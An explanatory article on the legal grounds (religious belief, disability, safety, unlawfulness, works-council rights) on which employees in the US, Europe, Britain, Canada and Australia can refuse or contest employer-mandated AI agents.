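# Workers' rights to refuse or contest AI agents required by their employer

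## What an employer-mandated AI agent is and why the employer may usually require it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions itself, such as sending email or changing files. Many employers now supply agents to their staff, and some make their use compulsory. A mandate is an instruction that staff must use an AI tool or let it run on their work machines. Employees who object to a mandate can look to the law on discrimination, safety, data protection, trade unions and works councils (workplace bodies elected by employees, with statutory rights towards the employer). Most of this law sets limits on the general rule that the employer decides how work gets done and with which tools, and that an employee who refuses risks discipline.

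### What an agent can do on a work machine

A chatbot produces text in a window. The employee chooses what to paste into it and what to do with the answer, and nothing in the company's systems changes until she acts. An agent that operates a computer runs in a loop. A program sends the model the task and an image of the screen, the model returns an action, such as a click or a line of typing, and the program performs it. The program then captures the screen again and repeats the process until the task ends or something interrupts it. Some agents connect directly to the mail server or the accounting system instead of using the screen, which makes little difference to the employee.

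Suppose an accounts clerk's employer tells her to run such an agent. It reads her screen and email and pays invoices under her login, so the ledger and the bank record every payment as hers. Anything she opens while it is running, including a note from her doctor, may be in the images sent to the model. Depending on how the employer sets approvals, the agent may ask her before each payment or pay a hundred invoices before she looks at one. The vendor can also replace the model behind the agent, so the software she tested in March may behave differently in June even though nobody at her company has changed a setting.

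How much an agent does without asking is a design choice that the worker using it does not usually make. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals with varying degrees of autonomy from human oversight, and cites a scale of five levels named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper criticizes such scales for assuming one user and one agent. In a workplace, the worker using the agent may have had no part in choosing the level, may gain nothing from the deployment, and may still have to answer for the result.

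### Four kinds of mandate

The clerk's instruction bundles together demands that an employer could also make separately, and the law treats them differently.

The simplest demand is that an employee use the tool. Employers measure this in log-ins, queries or tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors meter and bill AI use). Legally, this demand is the closest to an order to switch from one spreadsheet program to another, and it is the hardest to contest unless the employee has a specific ground, such as a disability or a task that would break the law.

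An employer may instead require only that she let the agent run in the background, and she need not type anything into it. She gives up information about herself, so the relevant rules are those on monitoring and personal data, as they are for Meta's tracking of its employees' computer activity.

Having the clerk supervise the agent's output raises a separate problem of responsibility. Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management. The bankers among them worked with automated underwriting systems that approved or denied loans, and had to explain to customers decisions they had not made. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". The sample is small and the systems were decision-support software, not agents that operate a computer, but the clerk is in a similar position if she must sign off on payments faster than she can check them.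 The questions are then who bears a loss and, in licensed professions, whether the supervision satisfies the professional's own duties.

Lastly, the employer may want the worker to supply data to train the agent, through recordings of her work or corrections of its mistakes. Data protection law applies again, and it raises the further question of whether data collected for one purpose may be used for another. Employees also have an economic reason to object, since the agent they train may replace them. According to *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026), a report on AI use in performance reviews by the Chinese business site Huxiu, some companies laid off employees who had helped to train a reliable AI tool, and one employee admitted to leaving the AI's errors uncorrected for fear of dismissal once it had learned the job.

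### How common mandates are

AI use at work is much easier to measure than compulsion to use it. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running tracker, found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. About half (49%) said their organisation had integrated AI and only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so, but these figures don't show how many employees had a choice about using it.

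The *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) provides the best figure on how common such mandates are. Ipsos ran it in June on a nationally representative sample for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group, and asked the 512 respondents who used AI at work at least a few times a month why they did so. Some 14% said it was only or mostly because their employer required it, and another 34% gave a mix of requirement and choice. These regular users were 39% of employed respondents, so roughly one employed person in twenty was using AI mainly because it was required, and nearly one in five at least partly for that reason. Mandates probably cover more workers than this, because the question missed anyone who is under a mandate but ignores it.

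HRTech Edge's *Survey Finds Most Companies Now Require Employees to Use AI* reports a much higher figure, with 58% of US companies requiring AI use, 24% in all roles and 34% in selected ones. The figure comes from a survey of 1,295 business leaders by AIResumeBuilder.com, a vendor. It is a share of companies, including those that require AI in only one department, while the Ipsos figure is a share of workers, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. The Ipsos figure is the better guide to how many employees face a mandate. Neither survey separates agents from chatbots.

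Some employers tie AI use to promotion or performance reviews. In February 2026, the consulting firm Accenture began monitoring some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools and treating "regular adoption" as a condition of promotion to leadership posts (Burleigh, 2026, *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI*). KPMG grades staff on AI in annual reviews, and Amazon's Ring business asks every applicant for promotion to explain how they use it. Google was making AI use part of its software engineers' reviews for the first time, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Barth (2026) in *Google, Meta, Amazon*. In China, Huxiu describes a Shenzhen internet company that expects programmers to generate over 80% of their code with AI and marks down those who fall short. It also describes programmers at small firms who pay for AI tokens out of their own wages.

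Some employers have since pulled back, largely because of cost. In June, Constantin reported in *Tokenminimizing* (2026) that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use and that Amazon had scrapped its usage leaderboard. By August, according to SHRM, the US association of human resources managers, Duolingo had dropped AI use as a separate performance measure and Accenture had asked staff to stop using AI for simple tasks such as emails. But the Washington Post reported in November 2026 that some employers still require a specific number of tokens or a certain amount of time on AI platforms (quoted in Slashdot, *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?*, 2026).

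### What happens to those who decline

The harshest case is IgniteTech, a software company whose chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced 80% of the staff after they resisted AI. Puri (2026), in *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI*, reports that Vaughan would do it again. The case is an outlier. In the AIResumeBuilder.com survey, 10% of the companies with a mandate said they fire employees who refuse, while 35% block promotions, 36% move the employee to another role and 65% offer training or coaching. These figures also come from a vendor, but it is believable that dismissal is less common than the other responses. This matters legally because a lost promotion is harder to contest than a dismissal.

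*U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell) reports Gallup data from early 2026 in which 62% of laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of those still employed. Technology workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have lost their jobs as those who used it more often. The overall pattern held after adjusting for age, education and industry. This correlation does not show that employers dismissed people for refusing to use AI, since people in shrinking roles may have had less use for it. Only 1% of laid-off workers named AI or automation as the main cause of their layoff.

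### The employer's right to direct the work

Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, defends the employer's position by comparing AI to computers. She argues that when computers arrived, nobody would have called it coercion to require an employee to use one (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *If you want to get promoted, you've got to do the things*). There is some evidence that requiring workers to use AI can lead them to adopt it when persuasion does not. CUHK Business School, in Hong Kong, describes a field study at a large Chinese online education company, where sales staff who had to use an AI tool for a limited period kept using it afterwards. The researchers had imposed the requirement only to test the tool fairly.

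A mandate can also lead employees to use an agent mainly to meet the requirement. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal assistant. More employees tried the assistant, but many submitted only about as many queries as were required, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company cut the target to 100, total queries fell by 30%, and repeated or unrelated queries made up about nine tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%. The original target was a poor one, but that does not make it unlawful, because courts do not generally ask whether a management decision was wise.

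Sweet's comparison works for the duty to use a tool, but it is weaker for the clerk's agent, because a 1990s computer did not pay invoices in her name. The legal default nevertheless applies to both the agent and the spreadsheet.

Countries differ in how far an employer must justify itself when a worker refuses to use an AI agent. In the United States, employment is presumed to be at will. The federal government's *Termination guidance for employers* explains that in every state except Montana, an employer may end the employment at any time and for any reason that is not illegal. It is illegal to dismiss someone for discriminatory reasons, for reporting unsafe practices, or for refusing to break the law. Outside those exceptions, an employer may dismiss a worker as soon as she refuses to use the agent, without showing that the agent works or that the order was sensible. Union contracts commonly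 replace this rule with a "just cause" standard, under which the employer must prove an adequate reason.

According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, the United States is one of a handful of countries where employment is mostly at will, and most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. French law requires a "real and serious" cause. Once an employee has served a qualifying period, British law requires the employer to have a fair reason for dismissal and to act reasonably in dismissing the employee for it.

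In Germany the test applies to the instruction as well as to the dismissal. Section 106 of the Trade Regulation Act lets the employer specify the content, place and time of work "at fair discretion", which means weighing both sides' interests. This power applies only where the contract, a works agreement (a binding agreement between employer and works council), a collective agreement with a union or a statute has not already settled the matter. The Munich labour court restated the rule in *Arbeitgeber kann im Rahmen seines Direktionsrechts Inhalt, Ort und Zeit der Arbeitsleistung* (2021), a case about working from abroad. A course handout from TH Wildau, a German technical university, cites the Federal Labour Court as holding that the employer's business interest normally prevails unless the instruction affects the employee's basic rights. A clerk employed to process invoices will therefore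 find it hard to argue that using new invoice software falls outside her contract. If the employer turns her post into a different, lower-graded job monitoring an agent, an instruction may no longer be enough. The employer would then need her agreement or a formal dismissal with an offer of new terms, which she can challenge in court where the dismissal protection statute applies.

Canada falls somewhere in between. In HRD's *Legal risks of firing employees who refuse to adopt AI tools*, employment lawyer Michelle McKinnon says that refusing a lawful and reasonable direction without valid justification may amount to just cause for dismissal, depending on the circumstances. She advises employers to ask for the employee's reason first, and expects it to be valid or reasonable "in 99% of cases". An employer without just cause can still end the employment by giving notice, so much of the dispute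 is about money. McKinnon's firm, Cassels, adds in *Michelle McKinnon Looks at Legal Risks of Firing Employees* (2025) that it matters whether the AI makes the job more efficient or changes its essence.

A fair-reason rule gives the clerk a hearing at which the employer must explain the order, but no right to work without the agent. The agent's access to her email, or its error rate, often first becomes relevant at this hearing.

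### Individual rights and collective ones

Everything so far concerns one employee and one employer, usually after the employer has decided to buy the agent. More than half of US employees told Gallup and Jobs for the Future, a work and education nonprofit, that they have less say than they want over new technology at work, according to the Washington Post passage on Slashdot. Many European systems give employees a say, in varying degrees, through a works council before an employer introduces an agent.

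A works council's weakest right is the right to information. The employer must tell the council about the planned agent but may then switch it on whatever the council thinks. A consultation right obliges the employer to wait for the council's opinion, though not to follow it, which gives the council time and a chance to persuade. Under a co-determination right, the employer may not act until the council agrees or a conciliation committee decides. In Germany, that committee has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision replaces the missing agreement. Co-determination still falls short of a veto, because the committee can approve the agent on conditions the council opposed. The United States has no general system of works councils. Where employees have a union, the employer must bargain in good faith over working conditions, which is more than consultation but does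 not require the union's consent.

Accenture's promotion rule may illustrate the practical effect of such differences. Burleigh reports that the firm exempted staff in 12 European countries, along with employees on US federal contracts and in some joint ventures. The article gives no reason for the exemptions. Stronger participation and data protection rights are a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the European ones.

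The clerk can exercise an individual right herself, but it covers only her own work. If she wins a religious exemption, the agent stops paying invoices at her desk but continues at her colleagues' desks. A participation right belongs to the works council, so she can only ask the council to use it, but it can cover many more workers. For example, a works agreement that requires human approval of every payment over a set amount binds the employer for the whole accounts department, including colleagues who were happy to let the agent run.

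## Refusing on grounds of belief or disability

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can exempt some employees from using tools their employer requires. Employers with at least 15 employees must accommodate a worker's religion, by making an exception or adjustment, unless doing so would cause "undue hardship on the conduct of the employer's business". The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) imposes a similar duty for disability. In HRD's *Can an employee refuse to use AI for religious reasons?*, employment lawyer James Paul said he now sees three or four requests for religious accommodation a week, compared with one every month or two before the pandemic. He was still waiting for the first court ruling on a request involving AI. How the law applies to AI therefore has to be inferred from older disputes, including those over Sunday shifts and hand scanners.

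### What counts as a religious belief

To refuse on religious grounds, an accounts clerk whose employer wants an AI agent to pay invoices under her login must first hold a sincere religious belief. The belief need not involve a god or a church, and she may be the only person who holds it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, includes moral and ethical beliefs held "with the strength of traditional religious views". In *Religious nature of a practice or belief*, the EEOC traces this test to *United States v. Seeger* (1965) and *Welsh v. United States* (1970), in which the Supreme Court extended conscientious objection to military service to men without conventional religious beliefs.

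The test still excludes personal preferences and social, political or economic philosophies, according to the EEOC's *Section 12* (2021), a manual chapter without the force of law. Courts look for a belief that addresses fundamental questions and belongs to a comprehensive system, as opposed to an isolated teaching. In one of the manual's examples, an employee refuses to cover a tattoo of her favourite band's logo because the band is "essentially her religion". Her refusal is not protected, however strongly she feels about the band.

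Most objections to AI fail as religious claims because they are secular. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw, in *Navigating Religious Accommodation Requests and Legal Risk* (2026), classes worries about jobs, the environment and creative thinking as secular, and worries about idolatry and humanity's role in creation as religious. But the subject of a worry does not decide whether it is religious, because a political view can also form part of a religious one. The EEOC's manual gives the example of two employees who follow the same vegetarian diet, one because of scripture and the other on her doctor's advice. Only the first has a religious claim. Likewise, a clerk may qualify if she refuses to use the agent because her faith requires her to protect the natural world, but not if she refuses only because she has read about how much electricity data centres use.

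Employers seldom gain by disputing the sincerity of a worker's religious objection. They may inquire when there is an objective reason for doubt. Law360's *Handling Religious Objections to AI Use* gives the example of an employee who complains about the learning curve, is told the tool is compulsory anyway, and only then mentions religion. Without a reason like that, disputing sincerity is "almost always a losing argument", according to David Miklas, another lawyer HRD interviewed.

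In *EEOC v. Consol Energy*, an evangelical Christian coal miner refused to use a biometric hand scanner that recorded attendance because he associated it with the "mark of the beast" in the Book of Revelation. The company argued with him about scripture. It also refused him a keypad that it had already given to employees with hand injuries, as lawyers at Ogletree Deakins point out in the National Law Review's *The Mark of the Bot* (2026). He won nearly $600,000, and the award was upheld on appeal. The scanner was not AI, but this is the closest decided case to one about a compulsory AI agent, and the miner won when employers could prove hardship more easily than they can now.

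### The conflict and the request

The belief must conflict with something the job requires, and the employee must tell the employer about the conflict. If a clerk believes that a person may not hand moral decisions to a machine, an order to let an AI agent approve payments conflicts with that belief, but an order to let it sort her inbox may not. FordHarrison's *Employers Should Prepare for Religious Objections to Workplace AI Use* advises employers to ask whether the employee objects to all AI or only to certain tools or tasks, because a narrow request may be easier to grant.

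The two sides then discuss what might resolve the conflict. The employer could let the clerk pay invoices by hand, give the agent's share of the work to a colleague, or move her to another post. Where managers grade staff on how often they log in or how many tokens they use, she may also need them to disregard her low score so that she doesn't lose a promotion because of the exemption. She has no right to the accommodation she prefers, because the Supreme Court held in *Ansonia Board of Education v. Philbrook* (1986) that an employer satisfies the statute by offering any reasonable one.

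### Undue hardship after *Groff v. DeJoy*

For decades, many lower courts excused employers from accommodating a worker's religion if doing so imposed more than a trivial ("de minimis") cost. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Gerald Groff, an evangelical mail carrier, refused to work on Sundays after the Postal Service began delivering for Amazon. The Postal Service gave his shifts to colleagues and disciplined him repeatedly until he resigned. The Court held that to refuse an accommodation, an employer must show that it would bring "substantial increased costs" for its particular business. Judges must consider the accommodation's practical effect, given the employer's nature, size and operating costs.

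The Court also said that extra work for the clerk's colleagues counts only if it affects the business, and that their resentment of religion or of her exemption does not count at all. If the employer's first solution, such as compulsory overtime for others, would be too costly, it must consider alternatives. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Groff should win.

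Suppose the clerk asks for an exemption in the week the agent arrives. She pays 40 invoices a day, and each takes four minutes longer by hand, so the exemption would take up an extra 2 hours and 40 minutes of her working time each day. A firm with two clerks might be able to call that burden substantial, but a company with thousands of staff would struggle to. At this stage, Miklas advises employers to look at how people did the job two or three years ago and go back to that.

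A year later that answer may no longer be available if the company has cancelled its licence for the old payment screen and invoices arrive in a queue that only the agent reads. Exempting the clerk would then mean running a second payment system, with its own audit trail, for one person. Later still, her job may consist of checking the agent's payments, leaving no manual work to return to her. She could propose that a colleague supervise the agent while she handles disputes with suppliers, but only while such work exists. Michael Steinberg, a partner at Seyfarth Shaw, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern* (2026) that an accommodation reasonable today may not be reasonable for the same employer in a year.

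The employer makes most of the decisions that raise the cost. A judge might have little sympathy for a company that scrapped the old screen after the clerk objected, but no court has ruled on this in a case involving AI.

### The exemptions of Erin Maus and David Durman

Press reports in 2026 identified two American workers with religious exemptions from AI. One, Erin Maus, is a software engineer at a technology and entertainment company in North Carolina. She is a Unitarian Universalist, a pluralistic religion that emphasises the inherent worth of every person. According to Futurism, she asked for an exemption in April on environmental and ethical grounds, and her employer agreed in mid-May. She now writes and reviews code by hand. Her denomination had published no position on AI, according to The A.V. Club's *Woman successfully nabs religious exemption from using AI at work*, so the request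 rested on her own beliefs. Maus reported finishing her tasks as fast as a colleague who used AI. One engineer's comparison is weak evidence about the technology, but an employer that accepted it would have had trouble finding a substantial cost in exempting her.

David Durman, a research administrator at the University of Kentucky, edits grant applications and works on compliance. He has been a Humanist for about 30 years. Maus's case prompted him to contact the American Humanist Association, which helped him write to the university in late August, and the university approved his request on 25 September. Nobody had ordered him to use AI. He asked in advance because he expected that somebody might, according to Mollman (2026), in *Can you get a religious exemption from using AI at work?*

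Durman objects to generative AI but not to tools such as autocorrect. He told Religion News Service that thinking through his work, and how he treats people, helps him develop as a moral person, and that handing over this labour "is undercutting my ability to be a moral actor" (quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Granted Religious Exemption Against Using AI at Work*). He also cited lost jobs, environmental damage and the theft of human creativity.

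The university excused him from personally using AI to complete his work, but it may still expect him to attend meetings that involve AI, work with colleagues who use it and submit documents through websites that run on it. It may also review the arrangement as the technology and his duties change. He is therefore much better protected against an order to use an AI tool than against an agent built into a system that everyone must use.

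Nugent (2026) explains in *The right to not use AI at work* that neither case sets a precedent, because both employers agreed and no court had to rule. An employer may agree because it expects to lose, or because agreeing is cheaper than hiring a lawyer. A less willing employer could have argued that three of Durman's grounds (jobs, the environment and creativity) are secular, since all three appear on Seyfarth Shaw's list of secular objections. Durman would then have had to show that they belong to a comprehensive Humanist ethic. His claim about personal moral responsibility looks stronger. Nugent objects that Durman could read what an AI system produces and apply his own judgment to it. That is a fair criticism of the philosophy but probably a weak legal defence, since American courts do not ask whether a religious belief is logical.

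### Disability

To request an adjustment on grounds of disability, an employee needs a condition that the law covers and an adjustment that would let her do the essential parts of her job. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Working with the Machine* (2026) lists assistive technology and changes to schedules or job structure as typical adjustments. Under the ADA, an employer can refuse if the adjustment would involve "significant difficulty or expense". A blind clerk whose screen reader loses its place whenever the agent moves the cursor could ask for an agent that connects directly to the accounting system, or ask to do the work manually.

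A New Jersey lawsuit concerns AI that monitors the worker, which also raises questions of monitoring law. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports the allegations of Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions. She alleges that in August 2026 the company told her that a system called Sentinel AI would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or some 160 times a day. She has lupus, an autoimmune disease, and feared that the pressure would cause a flare-up. Her doctor asked the company to make the monitoring intermittent or less frequent. The company allegedly replied that she could accept the monitoring, report daily to an office a six-hour round trip away, or lose her job, and it dismissed her on 8 September.

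These are allegations in a complaint, and the report, published on 8 October, a month after the dismissal, mentions no court findings and no response from Sutherland. Her lawyers rely on the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination and argue that the company neither discussed alternatives properly nor offered a reasonable one. If the facts are as she alleges, it helps her that she made a modest request and did not demand that the company switch the system off. Sutherland would therefore have to explain why it needed a photograph every three minutes from an employee who, by her account, had worked remotely since 2018 with good reviews. It could answer that office work was a reasonable alternative, in which case the length of her journey would matter a great deal.

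Disability law can also support a worker's demand to use AI, so one worker may need an exemption from software that another needs to do the job. Maynard Nexsen's *Use of AI Tools as a Reasonable Accommodation?* (2026) describes *Cedeno v. Walt Disney World Parks and Resorts*, a federal case in Florida about whether an employer may have to allow AI tools as an accommodation. The case was pending in March 2026.

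### Britain, Australia and Canada

British law is more open to secular convictions but gives no separate right to have them accommodated. Section 10 of the Equality Act 2010 protects "any religious or philosophical belief". In the leading case, *Grainger plc v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change, and in a moral duty to act on it, could qualify. The claimant must genuinely hold the belief, and it must be more than an opinion based on the present state of information. It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance. It must also be worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others.

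A clerk who believes that agents make too many mistakes would probably fail in a claim based on belief, because that is an opinion about the current software and the next model might change it. A clerk convinced that human beings must not delegate moral decisions has a better chance, but she would usually have to argue indirect discrimination, meaning that a rule applied to everyone puts people who share her belief at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The Act imposes a duty to make reasonable adjustments for disability but not for belief.

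Durman would have a weaker case in Australia. The Fair Work Act prohibits adverse action against an employee because of religion, but the High Court held in 1983 that a religion requires belief in something supernatural. O'Halloran (2026) concludes in *Can workers refuse to use AI on religious grounds?* that a personal conviction that AI is wrong is unlikely to qualify unless a recognised religion's doctrine supports it. A Catholic who relies on Vatican statements about AI and human dignity would have a stronger case. Even a religious employee must follow a lawful and reasonable direction, and the more central an AI tool is to the job, the easier it is for the employer to defend an order to use it.

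Ontario protects "creed" but not personal belief or philosophy. Under Canadian law, as under American law, a religious belief must be sincere, but the faith need not officially require it. The law firm Lerners says in *When Faith Meets the Algorithm* (2026) that an employer will find it harder to argue that exempting one person would cause hardship if it has described AI internally as "best practice" and staff can still work effectively without it.

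### One exemption at a time

All of these claims depend mainly on the person who objects and the burden of excusing her. Durman's university reached "100% deployment" of Microsoft's tools on a campus with more than 33,000 employees, according to a Microsoft case study that Mollman cites, and his exemption did not change anything for the other employees.

Exemptions may be harder to win when many workers ask for them. If one clerk in a department of twenty opts out of using the agent, the other nineteen can absorb the work. If twelve opt out, the employer has a much better case that further exemptions would be a substantial burden. A clerk who objects because the agent keeps paying the wrong supplier has no claim on these grounds unless she also has a religious or medical reason to refuse it.

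## Refusing because the work is dangerous, unlawful or against professional duty

Safety law lets workers refuse some dangerous work, most American states forbid dismissing an employee for refusing to break the law, and licensed professionals have duties that an employer cannot waive. Safety law is little help to an accounts clerk whose agent pays the wrong supplier, because the mistake injures nobody. The clerk has a better case for refusing if the agent falsifies the books or sends out legally protected data.

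### Dangerous work in the United States

American safety law gives employees no general right to walk off an unsafe job, but a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, makes a narrow exception. *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016) breaks this exception down into five requirements for federal investigators. The employee must reasonably fear death or serious injury, refuse in good faith, and have no reasonable alternative, such as a different task or an easy way to do the same task more safely. There must be too little time to have the danger removed through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety agency. Where possible, the employee must also have asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

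Investigators have sometimes applied the time requirement too strictly. In one of Garrahan's examples, an employer dismissed a labourer about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use. The department rejected his complaint because he had not contacted OSHA, without checking whether he had had time to.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Workers at an appliance factory in Ohio had to clear fallen parts from a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor, and in June 1974 one of them fell through it to his death. Less than two weeks later, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell complained to managers and contacted OSHA. The next night their foreman ordered them onto a section of the old screen. They refused, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands. Whirlpool argued that Congress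 had considered and rejected a right to stop work with pay, along with a power for officials to shut down plants. The Court upheld the regulation partly because it gave workers much less than that. The regulation did not require employers to pay for the hours not worked, and it let employees avoid only conditions that they believed gravely endangered "their own safety". Workers could not order the employer to repair the screen or clear other people from the area, and they risked dismissal if a court later found their refusal unreasonable.

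The clerk's case fails at the first requirement, even if the agent is about to empty the company's bank account. If the agent has been making the same mistake for weeks, she would also have had plenty of time to call an inspector. According to Garrahan, raising a safety concern can be protected even when a later refusal to work is not. One labourer reported infected hands and inadequate protective equipment before he was dismissed, and those reports were protected although his refusal to work probably was not. But a report about misdirected payments does not concern health or safety, so this statute would not protect it either.

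An agent that controls a machine can physically endanger the worker. Suppose a warehouse worker has to stand beside an agent-driven forklift that has twice failed to stop for people. If her manager refuses to take it out of service and orders her back into its path, she may meet all five requirements. Someone who supervises the forklift from a control room has a weaker claim, because the danger is to others. In another of Garrahan's examples, a worker refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless someone helped him avoid hitting pedestrians and colleagues. The department dismissed his complaint because he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury.

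Some transport workers have broader protection. The Surface Transportation Assistance Act protects commercial drivers who refuse to operate a vehicle because they reasonably fear that its hazardous condition will seriously injure them or the public. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* lists a separate refusal right for seamen alongside the general one. The general safety statute gives no equivalent protection to a nurse whose hospital lets an agent set drug doses, because the danger is to the patient.

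### Serious and imminent danger in Europe

The EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (89/391), which member states implement through national law, bars employers under Article 8(4) from penalising workers who leave their workstation in the event of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". Article 8(5) also covers danger to other people. Workers who cannot reach their supervisor must be able to take appropriate steps to avoid the consequences, and the employer may not punish them unless they were careless or negligent. A hospital technician who stops an agent-controlled pump during a night shift could rely on Article 8(5).

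In Britain, section 44 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 (*Part V Protection from suffering detriment in employment*) protects a worker from detriment if she leaves her workplace, or refuses to return, because she reasonably believes there is a serious and imminent danger that she cannot avert. It also covers appropriate steps to protect herself or "other persons" from such a danger, unless the steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have treated her as her employer did. Section 100 makes it unfair to dismiss an employee on the same grounds, as barrister Bourne-Arton explains in *Can an employee refuse to come to work*, and she needs no minimum period of service to claim. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), where a chef had refused to cook chicken that he thought unfit to eat, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "other persons" includes the public.

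A British nurse who disconnects an agent about to deliver what she reasonably believes is a dangerous dose is therefore in a much better position than an American nurse who relies on the OSHA regulation. The invoice clerk is no better off, because section 44 deals with "health and safety cases", which do not include a supplier's missing money.

### Stress as a safety risk

Office workers are more likely to suffer from the pace, monitoring or workload an agent brings. Safety specialists call these threats to mental health psychosocial risks. *Psychosocial risks at work* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service, cites a 2025 survey in which 48% of EU workers said digital tools set the speed or pace of their work and 28% said the tools increased their workload. The 1989 directive requires employers to prevent all workplace risks but does not mention psychosocial ones.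 National approaches range from binding rules in Belgium, Sweden and Finland to non-binding guidance in Ireland. In September 2026 the European Commission was still consulting employers and unions on whether to propose legislation or only guidance, as part of a quality jobs act planned for the end of the year.

Even where the law covers psychosocial risks, refusal rights are hard to use against them. A clerk who must approve 300 payments an hour may become ill after six months, but she will struggle to show on any particular morning that the danger is imminent. A regulator can act on wider evidence. *Recent developments in work health and safety law* (Betzien, Gillman and Gamlin, 2025) describes how SafeWork NSW, the safety regulator in New South Wales, Australia, stopped a redundancy process at the University of Technology Sydney. The university had invited about 800 staff to meetings about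 the possible loss of 150 academic jobs. On 2 September 2025, the day before the meetings, the regulator issued a prohibition notice because of a "serious and imminent risk of psychological harm". Betzien and colleagues knew of no earlier notice against a redundancy process.

The notice required the university to consult staff properly and manage the psychosocial risks before it released its plan. The notice never prohibited the job cuts, and SafeWork NSW lifted it after discussions with the university. On the same basis, an inspector could presumably stop an employer from introducing an AI agent, but only until the employer had dealt with the risk to staff.

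Australian workers can also stop work themselves if they have a reasonable concern about a serious risk to their health or safety from immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard. The statute defines health as both physical and psychological, so stress can meet this test, although it is excluded in the United States.

### New South Wales's law on digital work systems

New South Wales has gone further and explicitly covered AI in its safety law. Its parliament passed the Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act in February 2026. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which plainly includes an AI agent. A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of such systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

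NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) imposes a separate duty where a system allocates work. The business must consider whether the allocation leads to excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to unlawful discrimination. If the clerk's agent sends her payments to approve faster than she can read them, her employer would have to consider her workload, but the Act does not require it to consider whether the payments are correct.

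Union officials who hold a safety entry permit would be able to require "reasonable assistance" to access and inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach of safety law. A company that refuses could be fined up to A$66,770, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. This power matters more because a 2025 reform, also described by Betzien and colleagues, lets unions prosecute safety offences when SafeWork NSW declines to.

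Employers objected mainly to the inspections. Business NSW's *HEAVY‑HANDED AI RULES SET TO SLUG NSW BUSINESS* (2026), a press release from the state's main business lobby, warned that unions could gain access to scheduling software and company emails. It asked the state government to limit access to SafeWork NSW's own inspectors, consult businesses on guidelines for the new power and review the law after a year. By then the lower house had removed the word "software" from the definition to try to address the concern about email. The upper house added public consultation on the guidelines, a review and at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, but unions kept their power to inspect. Mallesons says it is still unclear how far the definition reaches, which is a reasonable worry because "automation" could cover much ordinary office software.

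Both sides may be overstating how much the law changes. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that permit holders could already inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. They gain only a right to the employer's help, but this matters with an AI agent because a permit holder looking at a clerk's screen could not find the approval settings or activity logs without someone to open them. Mallesons reports that many commentators think the general duty of care already covered AI before the new duties were added.

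Most of the Act had not taken effect by mid-2026. SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* shows that only provisions connected with developing the guidelines are in force. The rest cannot take effect until at least a month after the guidelines are published, and in June the regulator was still describing three stages of consultation. The opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next state election, due in March 2027.

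In the meantime, the existing duties apply, and national policy is moving in a similar direction. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, advises that changing an existing AI system can create safety risks, just as introducing a new one can, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. An employer that follows this guidance would reassess an agent when the vendor replaces its underlying model. In October 2026, a review of Australia's model workplace safety laws called for a national strategy on AI that would address surveillance, work intensity and workers' loss of control, according to the union federation ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026).

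### Refusing to break the law

Most American states limit at-will dismissal through a public-policy exception. In an early case, *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959), a California court allowed a claim by a union official who said he was dismissed for refusing to lie to a legislative committee. An employee generally has to identify a clear public policy, show that dismissals like hers would undermine it, and prove that she was dismissed for refusing. The employer can answer that it had another, legitimate reason for the dismissal.

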